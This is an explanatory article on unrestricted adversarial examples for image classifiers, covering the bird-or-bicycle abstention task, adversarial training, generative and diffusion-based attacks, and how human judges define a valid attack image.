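# Training image classifiers to avoid confident errors on chosen classes when attackers may submit any image

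## The task: no confident mistakes on chosen classes, whatever the image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as bird or bicycle. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Training on labelled photographs sets the adjustable numbers, called weights, in that arithmetic. These classifiers are very accurate on new photographs of the same sort, but they also make mistakes that no person would make, sometimes with reported confidence close to 100%.

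Most research on these mistakes concerns an attacker who takes a photograph that the classifier gets right and changes each pixel by a small amount. The problem is harder when the attacker may submit any image. To compensate, the classifier may decline to give a label, and it only has to meet one requirement, which is never to confidently put a member of one chosen class into another. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) sets out this version of the problem for a deliberately simple pair of classes, birds and bicycles. The classifier may fail to recognise a strange picture of a bird, but it must not confidently call it a bicycle.

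### Scores, softmax and confidence

For each image, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers, one score per class, which engineers call logits. A function named softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With $l_k$ for the score of class k, *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) gives the standard formula, which written out for one class is

$$s_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(l_j)}$$

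The network predicts the class with the largest $s_k$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose a network with only two classes gives a picture scores of 4 for bird and 1 for bicycle. Softmax turns these into about 95% for bird. The result depends only on the gap between the scores, so 104 and 101 would also give 95%, while a gap of 10 would give 99.995%. The two shares always add up to 1, so the network divides the full 100% between bird and bicycle even for a photograph of a teapot.

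A classifier's reported confidence of 95% does not necessarily mean it has a 95% chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed on several vision and language tasks that modern networks' confidences do not represent true probabilities. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), most models are slightly overconfident on data like their training data and tend to become more overconfident as the data become less similar to it. On images very unlike the training data, confidence can be meaningless. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, easily found pictures that were unrecognisable to people but that good networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Acting only on high-confidence answers is therefore weak protection against someone who chooses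 the images.

### Adversarial examples and norm balls

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen so that a classifier gets it wrong, even though people can easily see the right answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the change to an image that most increased a network's error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to alter the network's label. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

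*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of how such a small change to an image can have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score shifts by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even when ε is small. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a single step of this kind gave one of the paper's networks an error rate of 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

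Researchers usually fix the size of the change in advance. A norm ball contains all images within a fixed numerical distance of a given image, for example those in which no pixel value changes by more than 8 out of 255. Its great convenience is that the labels come free. A photograph of a bird with such small changes still shows a bird, so nobody needs to look at what the attacker made. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, point to this assumption when they explain what earlier work could take for granted. An unrestricted adversarial example need not lie near any known image, and human judgement alone decides whether it counts. (Usage varies: *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation, keeps a reference image in its definition and leaves out pictures that an attacker generates from nothing.)

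Any claim that a classifier withstands attack should come with a threat model, which states what the attacker may submit, knows and wants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a range of rules for what the attacker may submit. At the strict end, the attacker is given a photograph and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect. Looser rules allow visible changes as long as the content survives, as when pirates crop a pay-per-view boxing match or re-film it from a television screen. Still looser rules allow any picture with the required content, such as any picture of a cat. The bird-or-bicycle attacker has roughly this last freedom.

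Brown and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who has the model's code and weights, because they want models that make no confident mistakes, even ones that are hard to find.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples that are fresh at every step, made against the network as it currently stands. Goodfellow and colleagues had an early form of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a single min-max problem:

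$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and x and y for a photograph and its correct label from the distribution D of ordinary data. The change δ comes from an allowed set S, usually a norm ball, and the loss L is large when the network's answer is badly wrong. For each photograph, the attack (the inner maximum) picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. Training (the outer minimum) picks the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses over photographs as small as possible.

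Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner part. The attacker works out which direction raises the loss for every pixel, takes a small step that way, moves back into the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. A small loss for every allowed change would guarantee that no allowed attack succeeds, but this procedure finds a high point of the loss without proving that it is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find much higher losses, though they conceded that isolated higher points might still exist.

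Progress has been slow even inside the ball. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust one for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, correctly labels 93.6% of clean test photographs and 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. This network therefore fails on about a quarter of the photographs, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without an attack. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved.

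We can't simply let S contain every possible change, because the formula gives x + δ the same label y as x. This is harmless when δ stays within a small ball. With no limit on δ, a photograph of a bird could be changed into one of a bicycle, and training would penalise the network for not calling it a bird. Images far from known photographs therefore need someone to label them, which is a large part of what makes the unrestricted problem different in kind from the one with the ball.

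### Abstaining and coverage

To abstain is to give no class label. The literature on this is older than deep learning, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought it to modern image classifiers. They pair an ordinary classifier f with a selection function g, where g(x) is 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers. The selective risk is the error rate among those answers alone:

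$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

with ℓ equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If a system labels 800 of 1,000 photographs and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%.

The simplest selection function is a threshold on softmax confidence. It works surprisingly well on ordinary data, even though softmax confidences are unreliable as probabilities, because they only have to rank images sensibly. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a CIFAR-10 network with 93.54% accuracy and asked for an error rate of at most 1%. Their method picked a threshold that gave 78.56% coverage on test photographs with a measured error of 0.92%, and the 1% limit held with a probability of 99.9%. The guarantee requires future images to come from the same distribution as the sample used to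 set the threshold, and an attacker who chooses the images breaks that condition.

Two standard variants come closer to the bird-or-bicycle task. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the bounded-abstention model, which minimizes selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) treats each of two classes separately. Each class has a region of images that should contain nearly all its members, and the classifier abstains where the regions overlap. This allows a tight limit on errors for a chosen class. Both variants still measure error as a probability, and even an error probability of one in a million doesn't protect against an attacker who has found an image that causes an error and can submit it every time.

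### The goal, stated formally

Write J(x) for the label that all human judges give to an image x, and leave it undefined when any judge dissents or finds the picture unclear. Let C be the set of chosen classes, here bird and bicycle, and let F(x) be the classifier's output, which is either a class in C or "abstain". Then the goal is

$$\text{for every image } x \text{ with } J(x) = y \in C: \quad F(x) \in \{y, \text{abstain}\}$$

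$$\text{while} \quad \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[F(x) \neq \text{abstain}\right] \geq 0.8$$

The upper line covers every possible image. The lower line covers only ordinary photographs of the chosen classes. Without it the task would be trivial, because a useless program that abstained on every image would never make a confident mistake. Brown and colleagues therefore require 80% accuracy on a private set of clean photographs, but let the model abstain on everything an attacker sends. The 80% threshold is a choice, and a higher one would make the task harder because the classifier would have to label more of the odd-looking but genuine photographs.

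We can picture the space of all images as a bird region and a bicycle region, separated by a wide strip where the classifier abstains. The designer can make the strip as wide as they like, as long as at least four in five ordinary photographs fall outside it. But no image that everyone calls a bird may fall in the bicycle region.

A classifier makes a confident mistake when, instead of abstaining, it gives a wrong label to an image that all human judges assign to another chosen class. "Confident" means only that the classifier answered. Calling every car a bicycle is not a confident mistake, since cars belong to neither chosen class, and labelling the unrecognisable pictures of Nguyen and colleagues does not count either. A panel of people meets the goal automatically because its verdict defines the right answer, but whether a trained network can meet it is an open question.

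### How little the norm balls cover

Every image in a small ball around a clear photograph of a bird still shows a bird, so the unrestricted goal includes the norm-ball problem. The reverse does not hold, and Brown and colleagues make the point by counting. An image of 229 by 229 pixels has 52,441 pixels. If each takes one of 256 values, there are 256^52,441 possible images. Now draw a ball around a test photograph, allowing each pixel to move by 16 either way. That leaves about 32 values per pixel and so about 32^52,441 images in the ball. The 2014 test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 40,152 images by their count. Even if none of the balls overlap, their share of all images is

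$$\frac{40{,}152 \times 32^{52{,}441}}{256^{52{,}441}} = \frac{40{,}152}{8^{52{,}441}} \approx \frac{1}{10^{47{,}354}}$$

The paper's appendix gives 1 in 10^4,494, which does not follow from its formula. The correct figure is far smaller, and the conclusion still holds. Colour images have three values per pixel, which would roughly triple the exponent.

The count proves less about birds than its size suggests, because nearly all of those possible images are static that no judge would assign to any class, and the goal does not cover them. The share of recognisable bird images that lie inside the balls would be more informative, but nobody can count recognisable bird images. Still, a photograph taken tomorrow will almost certainly differ from every test photograph by more than 16 in at least one pixel, and so lie outside all the balls, where a guarantee about the balls does not apply.

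Direct evidence also shows that robustness within a ball does not carry over to images outside it. Brown and colleagues note that a defence against small pixel changes does not stop an attacker who rotates the picture slightly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed with high confidence. For each picture, at least one of the two classifiers was confidently wrong. Reznik and Sipper then showed the pictures to 60 people and asked them to choose between two categories. All four classifiers predicted the answers better than chance, but less well than the majority view of the other participants did. Some of the pictures may have been unclear, and participants had to pick a category anyway, so the differences between their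 answers and the classifiers' labels are not a direct count of confident mistakes.

### Why only some classes

The goal makes sense only where people agree on the label. If half the judges see a bird and half see something else, the classifier has no correct answer to be judged against. Brown and colleagues note in a footnote that the guarantee may be achievable only on a limited set of unambiguous tasks. They chose birds and bicycles because people can reliably label any image for this task and because machine learning already reaches perfect accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They also wanted a task too hard to solve without machine learning, since a hand-written solution would teach nothing about learned ones.

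To make the task as easy as possible for the defender, Brown and Olsson exclude every picture that people find ambiguous or not obvious, such as a bird riding a bicycle or an aerial view of a park. The rules for judges are stricter still. The bird must fill at least half of the image, with nothing in front of it and no part cut off, and it must be a real bird rather than a painting or a toy. It is also hard to settle who should decide disputed cases. These rules exclude some cases that matter on a road, such as a half-hidden pedestrian at dusk, so a classifier could meet the goal in full and still fail on them.

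### Why anyone wants so strict a guarantee

The motive is safety. Brown and colleagues argue that good average performance can mislead, because systems that have it still make egregious errors in the worst case, and in some settings one confident error is a catastrophe. Their example is a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is. A less serious example is a home assistant that mishears a name and texts a private message to the wrong person. If it had detected its uncertainty, it could have asked the user. Abstaining is useful because it lets someone or something else make the decision while there is still time.

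A classifier with a low average error rate can also still make mistakes if it is used often enough. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes a million in a little over nine hours, so an error rate of one in a million may not be low enough, even without an attacker. Brown and colleagues want the guarantee to cover accidents of this kind as well as deliberate attacks. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applies the same reasoning to text. Its premise is that powerful AI systems may one day work in settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and its experiments train a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt.

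Testing a finite number of images cannot establish a claim about every image, so several kinds of evidence are needed. Attacks can refute the claim, and human judgements determine what counts as a mistake. Theorems and certificates cover whole sets of images at once. Training experiments, contests and records of deployed systems show how classifiers perform in practice.

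## Attack experiments: how images outside a norm ball are made

An attacker who leaves the norm ball needs some other way of making pictures. Most published attacks use a program G that turns a list of numbers w into an image. The numbers might be an angle of rotation, a change of colours or the input to an image generator. The attacker then searches for numbers that give the classifier a high loss:

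$$\max_{w \in W} \; L(\theta, G(w), y)$$

Here y is the class that people should see in the picture, and W is the range of settings that the attacker allows. This looks like the inner maximum of adversarial training, with w in place of δ, but y is less certain to be correct than it is inside a small ball, where the label cannot change. It is only as reliable as the program that makes the image, so each attack needs its own reason for expecting people to still see a bird.

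### Rotation and shift

The simplest attack only rotates a photograph and shifts it horizontally and vertically. In 2017 Engstrom and colleagues found successful combinations by grid search. The attacker lists values for the angle and each shift, runs every combination through the classifier and keeps the picture with the highest loss. For example, 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts give 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 pictures per photograph. The attacker needs the classifier's outputs but not its weights.

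A bird tilted by a few degrees is still a bird, so its true class is almost as certain as it would be inside a norm ball. Handwritten digits need more care, because a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels puts dark pixels where light ones were along the edges of objects, which changes many values by far more than 8 out of 255 and takes the picture outside the ball. Unlike most attacks, this one has a grid small enough to test in full, but a classifier that labels all 775 pictures correctly may still fail at an angle between two grid points.

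### Colour and texture

Colour attacks adjust a photograph's hue, saturation or colour channels, and texture attacks alter its surface patterns or style. Bhattad and colleagues built cAdv for colour and tAdv for texture. An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradient of the loss, much as projected gradient descent does with pixels, which is more efficient than a grid search. These changes preserve the image's true class as long as people recognise the object mainly by its shape. A recoloured bicycle is still a bicycle, but recolouring a lemon can make it look like a lime.

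Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten networks. ResNet-50, a widely used network, mislabelled 7.0% of the unaltered photographs. It mislabelled 97.2% of the recoloured pictures and 99.0% of the retextured ones when the attacker had its weights. The same pictures were much less effective in a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes images against one network and submits them to another. The other nine networks mislabelled an average of 32.0% of the recoloured pictures and 26.0% of the retextured ones, compared with about 7% without an attack.

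These figures count any wrong label among ImageNet's 1,000 classes as a success, even one breed of dog mistaken for another. Causing a particular wrong label is much harder. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) reports that NCF, which it calls the strongest colour attack, made ResNet-50 predict a chosen wrong class only 1.15% of the time. A 97% success rate on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of how often recolouring would make a classifier label a bird as a bicycle.

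### Images generated from nothing

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) generated attack images without starting from a photograph. They used a class-conditional generator g, a network that takes a list of random numbers z and a class y and returns a new image of that class. They trained it as part of a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A third network, the auxiliary classifier c, predicts the class of each image.

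To attack a classifier f, Song and colleagues choose a source class, which people should see, and a target class, which f should report. They then search for the z that makes a weighted sum of three terms as small as possible:

$$\min_{z} \left( \mathcal{L}_0 + a\,\mathcal{L}_1 + b\,\mathcal{L}_2 \right)$$

Here a and b are positive weights that the attacker sets, and the terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

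$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the term that, when minimised, pushes f towards a confident wrong answer. For example, if the source is 3 and the target is 8, the term is 4.6 when f gives the picture a 1% confidence of being an 8, and 0.01 when the confidence is 99%.

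The term $\mathcal{L}_1$ keeps the search near a random starting point $z^0$. It is zero while each of the m numbers in z stays within ε of its starting value, and it grows steadily beyond that. Without it, the search might end at the same picture every time.

The term $\mathcal{L}_2$ penalises pictures that the auxiliary classifier c does not recognise as a 3, to keep the true class unchanged. Song and colleagues hoped that c and the target classifier f would make largely unrelated mistakes, so a picture that fools f would seldom fool c. But c is also a neural network and could make the same mistakes as f.

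Five crowd workers labelled each picture, with the option to say it belonged to no class, and the majority vote decided the label. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority vote matched the known label 99.6% of the time. This was a serious check, though a majority is a weaker requirement than unanimous agreement.

The attacked networks were among the best-defended of the time. Two of them, trained on the digit collection MNIST, came with certificates. A certificate is a computed proof that a network keeps a property on every input in a stated set, here a norm ball in which no pixel changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the stronger network, by Kolter and Wong, the proof guarantees that attacks inside the ball succeed on at most 5.8% of the digits. Song and colleagues made 1,000 pictures for each digit, all of which this network misclassified, and the workers assigned 88.8%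 of them to the intended digit. For the other certified network, the figure was 86.6%. Neither result contradicts a certificate, because the pictures lie outside the balls.

For three more networks, all adversarially trained on norm balls, Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pair of source and target classes.

| Images and task | Correct on ordinary images | Success of a norm-ball attack | Success of Song and colleagues' attack |
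|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, photographed digits | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, female or male faces | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two attack columns are not directly comparable, since the norm-ball attack succeeded with any wrong label, while the generated pictures had to produce a particular one. Still, the gap on MNIST is large enough to show that resistance to attacks inside the ball did not carry over to pictures outside it. In a variant, Song and colleagues added a small trainable noise pattern to each generated picture. This raised the success rate to 91.6% on SVHN, lowered it to 86.7% on CelebA and made almost no difference on MNIST.

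The 88.8% figure measures how often the pictures found by the search still look like the intended digit. It is not an error rate, because the search keeps going until the network is wrong. The same network labels 98.2% of ordinary test digits correctly. The experiment shows that many mistakes exist and that a search can find them, but it doesn't measure what share of all recognisable digits the network would get wrong.

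Many of these mistakes are also specific to one network. Song and colleagues gave the valid MNIST pictures that had fooled the adversarially trained network to a copy trained without adversarial examples, and it labelled 95.1% of them correctly.

### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent attacks use diffusion models, which make far more realistic pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes an image $z_0$ with random noise ε,

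$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon$$

and a network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as t grows, so at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, the model behind several of these attacks, does this on a compressed version of the image, the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels.

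A diffusion model can denoise an image without adding fresh randomness, and running this process backwards is called inversion. Inversion turns a photograph into a noisy latent from which the model can rebuild nearly the same photograph. If an attacker changes the latent first, the rebuilt picture differs from the original in content as well as in pixel values, for example in the shape of a leaf or the folds of a curtain. The diffusion model is meant to keep the picture natural, while the prompt and the changed latent's closeness to the original are meant to preserve its class.

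Jiang and colleagues change the latent at the noisiest point. In each of ten rounds they move every number in it by 0.04 in the direction that raises a network's loss, without going more than 0.4 from the start. They also steer the last ten denoising steps. A half-denoised picture would confuse the network, so at each step they estimate what the finished latent will be,

$$\hat z_0 = \left( z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon \right) / \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

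where $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise that the model predicts at that step. They blend this estimate with the original photograph's latent before passing the decoded picture to the network. Small changes to a latent can alter a picture beyond recognition, so before the attack they also fine-tune a small set of extra weights that make the diffusion model hold on to the photograph.

The strongest version of this attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.7% of the photographs and transferred to the other nine networks with an average success rate of 88.0%. As a control, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the photographs with the fine-tuned model but without an attack. This raised the average error only from 6.8% to 7.6%, so the mistakes come from the steering rather than from flaws in the diffusion model.

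In *IDATA* (2026), Pan, Chen and colleagues enter the process later, at step 20 of 50. They split the latent into coarse structure and fine detail and change only the coarse part, because changes to the fine part tend to produce visible artefacts and to depend on the particular network. Their loss also penalises visible differences from the original. Pictures made against ResNet-50 fooled it 97.7% of the time and ten other networks 62.7% of the time on average. Following the gradient back through many denoising steps normally takes a lot of memory, so they recompute the intermediate steps instead of storing them, which cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

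Neither the weights nor a substitute network is necessary. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use only the probabilities that the victim returns. At each of the last five denoising steps, their best method tries random changes u to the latent x and records how much each one raises S, the log-probability of the leading wrong class:

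$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \left[ S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x) \right] u_k$$

The attacker averages q such trials, each of size η, to get a rough uphill direction, then steps in that direction. With at most 720 queries per photograph, this attack lowered the average accuracy of eleven networks from 89.4% to 12.1%.

Adding a push towards the runner-up class during denoising lowered it further, to 6.1%. This step is also the most likely to change the image's true class. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can introduce features of the competing class. If the runner-up for a bird is a bicycle, for example, the diffusion model is now drawing a picture that is partly of a bicycle, and a classifier that reports the bicycle is not making a mistake.

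Diffusion models can also generate attack images without a source photograph. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, start from a class name, which a language model expands into a fuller prompt, such as a goldfish swimming in a bowl. The victim classifier's gradient steers the denoising towards a wrong class. The prompt has to make the image show the true class, and Du and colleagues found that short prompts often produced the wrong object. The images are meant for CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people should solve and programs should fail. They claim a success rate close to 99.4% against a network whose details the attack did not use.

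Zhang and colleagues work from a small set of photographs of one object, such as a particular corgi. They fine-tune a diffusion model on that set plus generated variations, which gives a distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ over pictures of the dog. They combine it with a distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ that favours pictures the victim assigns to the target class,

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{target}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid \text{object})$$

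and draw samples from the product. A picture is likely only if both factors are reasonably large, that is, if it shows the dog and the victim calls it, say, a teapot. Pose, viewpoint and background are all free to vary, which leaves much more room than the neighbourhood of one photograph. Zhang and colleagues paired 26 objects with 30 target classes and kept the best of ten samples for each pair. ResNet-50 gave the chosen wrong label in 97.8% of the 780 cases. The equivalent attack from a single photograph managed 59.2%.

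### Confidence, and whether the class survives

The success rates for attacks on ImageNet networks include every image with a wrong top label, however low its confidence. At each step, Chen and colleagues' procedure stops pushing toward an error once the label is wrong. They also tested a rival attack whose images end up so close to the boundary between two classes that many return to the correct class when their pixel values are rounded for saving. A classifier that can abstain would probably do so on such images. An attacker who knows the confidence threshold can keep going until the image exceeds it, but the image may become less realistic. In a user study of whether images kept the original object, Zhang and colleagues' samples scored 0.97 when selected for the lowest confidence in the wrong class and 0.88 when selected for the highest.

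Few of the other recent results have had such a check. Jiang, Pan and Chen and their colleagues rely on automatic measures of image quality, which compare statistics or features of the pictures but do not establish what a person would say they show. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) found that few publications on unrestricted attacks test their claims on people. *SCOOTER* found that people easily tell attacked pictures from authentic ones, though a picture can look doctored and still plainly show a bird. In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, ACA, an earlier diffusion attack that does well in several of the comparison tables, scored only 0.28. Requiring that one particular dog stay recognisable is stricter than requiring that it still look like a dog, but some of ACA's reported successes may well be pictures that no longer show their original class.

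### Guess-and-check

An attacker can also submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Because the photographs are unaltered, the attack doesn't make their true class any less clear.

The ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested mislabelled between 3.5% and 12.1% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker who submitted 1,000 of them would succeed with 35 to 121. Some of these errors will be confusions between similar classes or questionable labels in the dataset. The rate also depends on how the images are prepared. Inception-v3 mislabelled 4.8% in the tests by Jiang and colleagues but 19.5% in those by Pan and colleagues, who resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels.

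A bird-or-bicycle classifier that may abstain should make far fewer mistakes, but the attacker can try far more photographs. If a fraction p of suitable photographs causes a confident mistake, the chance of finding at least one among n independent photographs is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one photograph in a million causes a mistake, an attacker who tries a million random photographs has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one who tries three million has a 95% chance. Unlike the other attacks, guess-and-check can estimate how common mistakes are, but only for the source of the photographs, which must be known and sampled at random. The test set ImageNet-A was made by collecting failures, so it shows that mistakes exist but not how common they are.

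### Networks trained only against small changes

Pan et al. and Chen et al. attacked the same four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, so their results can be roughly compared. The first and last rows come from Chen et al. and the others from Pan et al.

| What the attacker does | Average share of wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unaltered photographs) | 16.8% |
| Changes pixels directly (PI-FGSM), transferred | 21.0% |
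| Changes colours (cAdv), transferred | 31.7% |
| Changes diffusion latents (*IDATA*), transferred | 62.8% |
| Changes diffusion latents with up to 720 queries to the victim | 90.4% |

The pixel attack adds only about four points to the error rate, so the training helped against the kind of change it used. It gave little protection against changes to a diffusion latent, and almost none once the attacker could query the network itself. The tables of Jiang and colleagues show the same pattern, with three of these four networks mislabelling 71% to 74% of transferred diffusion images.

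However, these networks are old. Zhang and colleagues trace two of them to work published in 2017 and 2018, and adversarial training has improved since. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, another adversarially trained network, ViT-B-CvSt, was more robust. It mislabelled 8.4% of clean photographs, 11.3% of retextured ones, 20.6% of recoloured ones and 42.1% of images from their strongest diffusion attack. Targeted images transferred even less well. When Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on three adversarially trained networks, the chosen wrong class was among the top five predictions in at most 6.4% of cases.

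Neither result shows safety against a white-box attacker, because both sets of pictures were made to fool a different network. Low success can also mean that the attack is weak. Chen and colleagues tried six search methods on the same eleven undefended networks. With 60 queries per step, the networks' average accuracy was 79.6% under SimBA, which changes one number in the latent at a time, and 21.3% under a method that changes all the numbers at once. Testing with SimBA alone would have missed most of the mistakes, and a bird-or-bicycle classifier that withstands every method in the table could likewise make mistakes that those methods don't find.

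## Studies with human judges: who decides the right label

When an attack isn't limited to a norm ball around a labelled image, only people can judge what the attacked image shows. Every success rate for an unrestricted attack therefore also depends on a measurement of human judgement, which has its own errors.

Researchers have to decide which judges to ask, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree. Three published definitions differ on these points, and a picture that meets one may not meet another.

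### Three definitions of an unrestricted adversarial example

The shortest definition comes from Song and colleagues. They assume an oracle o, an idealised judge who gives one label to every image in a set O. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier f are then

$$\{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The oracle o represents human evaluation, and the set O should contain every image that looks realistic to people. The difficulty is that nobody can write down either o or O. The experiments used the majority vote of five crowd workers in place of the oracle.

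Brown and colleagues use a questionnaire instead. At least three judges, whom they call taskers, say whether the image contains a bird anywhere, and then whether it contains a bicycle. Toys, cartoons and other depictions count as a yes. Taskers can answer "definitely yes" or "definitely no", or give their best guess in either direction if they are unsure. Someone who answers "definitely yes" also declares confidence that no other tasker will guess "no", so taskers must predict each other's answers as well as report what they see.

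If one class is definitely absent and the other may be present, the tasker marks the pixels of the largest bird or bicycle and confirms that it is whole, uncovered, and either real or photorealistically rendered. The image counts only if every tasker is certain about both classes, the object passes these checks, and it fills at least half of the picture.

Under these rules, a depiction of an object does not count as the object, and it can disqualify an image. A painting of a bird does not count as a bird, and a photo of a bicycle with a bird sticker on its frame also fails, because a bicycle image must definitely contain no depiction of a bird. The half-image rule is hard to apply to bicycles because they are mostly empty space. The instructions do not specify whether the space between the spokes counts, and if it does not, few bicycles would pass.

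The definition in *SCOOTER* starts from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker turns x into x′ by some change that is not limited to a norm ball. Write h(x) for the label that people give x most often, and r(x) for a person's rating of how modified x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if

$$h(x') = h(x)$$

$$f(x') \neq h(x')$$

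$$\left| \mathbb{E}[r(x')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x)] \right| \leq \Delta$$

For an attack to succeed, the most common human label must stay the same, the classifier must give a different one, and people must on average find the altered images about as authentic as images from the original source, within a tolerance Δ. Because the source sets the standard of authenticity, attacked ImageNet pictures may have low resolution and poor lighting, as many old pictures in ImageNet do. If the originals were cartoons, the attacked pictures would only have to pass as cartoons.

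The table shows how the definitions treat six pictures, supposing that the classifier gives each of them the wrong label.

| Picture | Unanimous taskers | Human oracle | Altered original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic bird that a program generated from nothing | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Unaltered photograph of a whole bird, filling most of the frame | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
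| The same photograph in glaringly wrong colours, still plainly a bird | Counts | Only if it looks realistic | Does not count |
| Bird half hidden by leaves, with changes that nobody notices | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Cartoon bird, slightly altered | Does not count | Only if it looks realistic | Counts if the originals are cartoons |
| Realistic, subtly altered photograph that three of five people call a bird and two cannot place | Does not count | Counts by majority vote | Counts if the original had the same top label |

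The definition in *SCOOTER* suits its purpose of measuring how well attackers hide their changes. It is too narrow for the bird-or-bicycle goal, which a confident mistake on any of the first three pictures would violate. A majority vote is too generous to the attacker, because a picture can pass even when two people in five cannot tell what it shows, and a classifier's mistake on such a picture is excusable.

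### Whether people notice the manipulation

Papers on unrestricted attacks often claim that people cannot see anything wrong with the pictures. *SCOOTER* tests this claim on six published attacks, three that change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255. The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each show a single object and that this network labels correctly.

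Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. They took a colour-blindness test, then had to pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person who passed rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six extra pictures served as attention checks. The final sample had 346 participants, with 50 to 74 for each attack.

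The study used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule this out. An ordinary significance test would not be enough, because it may fail to find a difference simply because the sample is too small.

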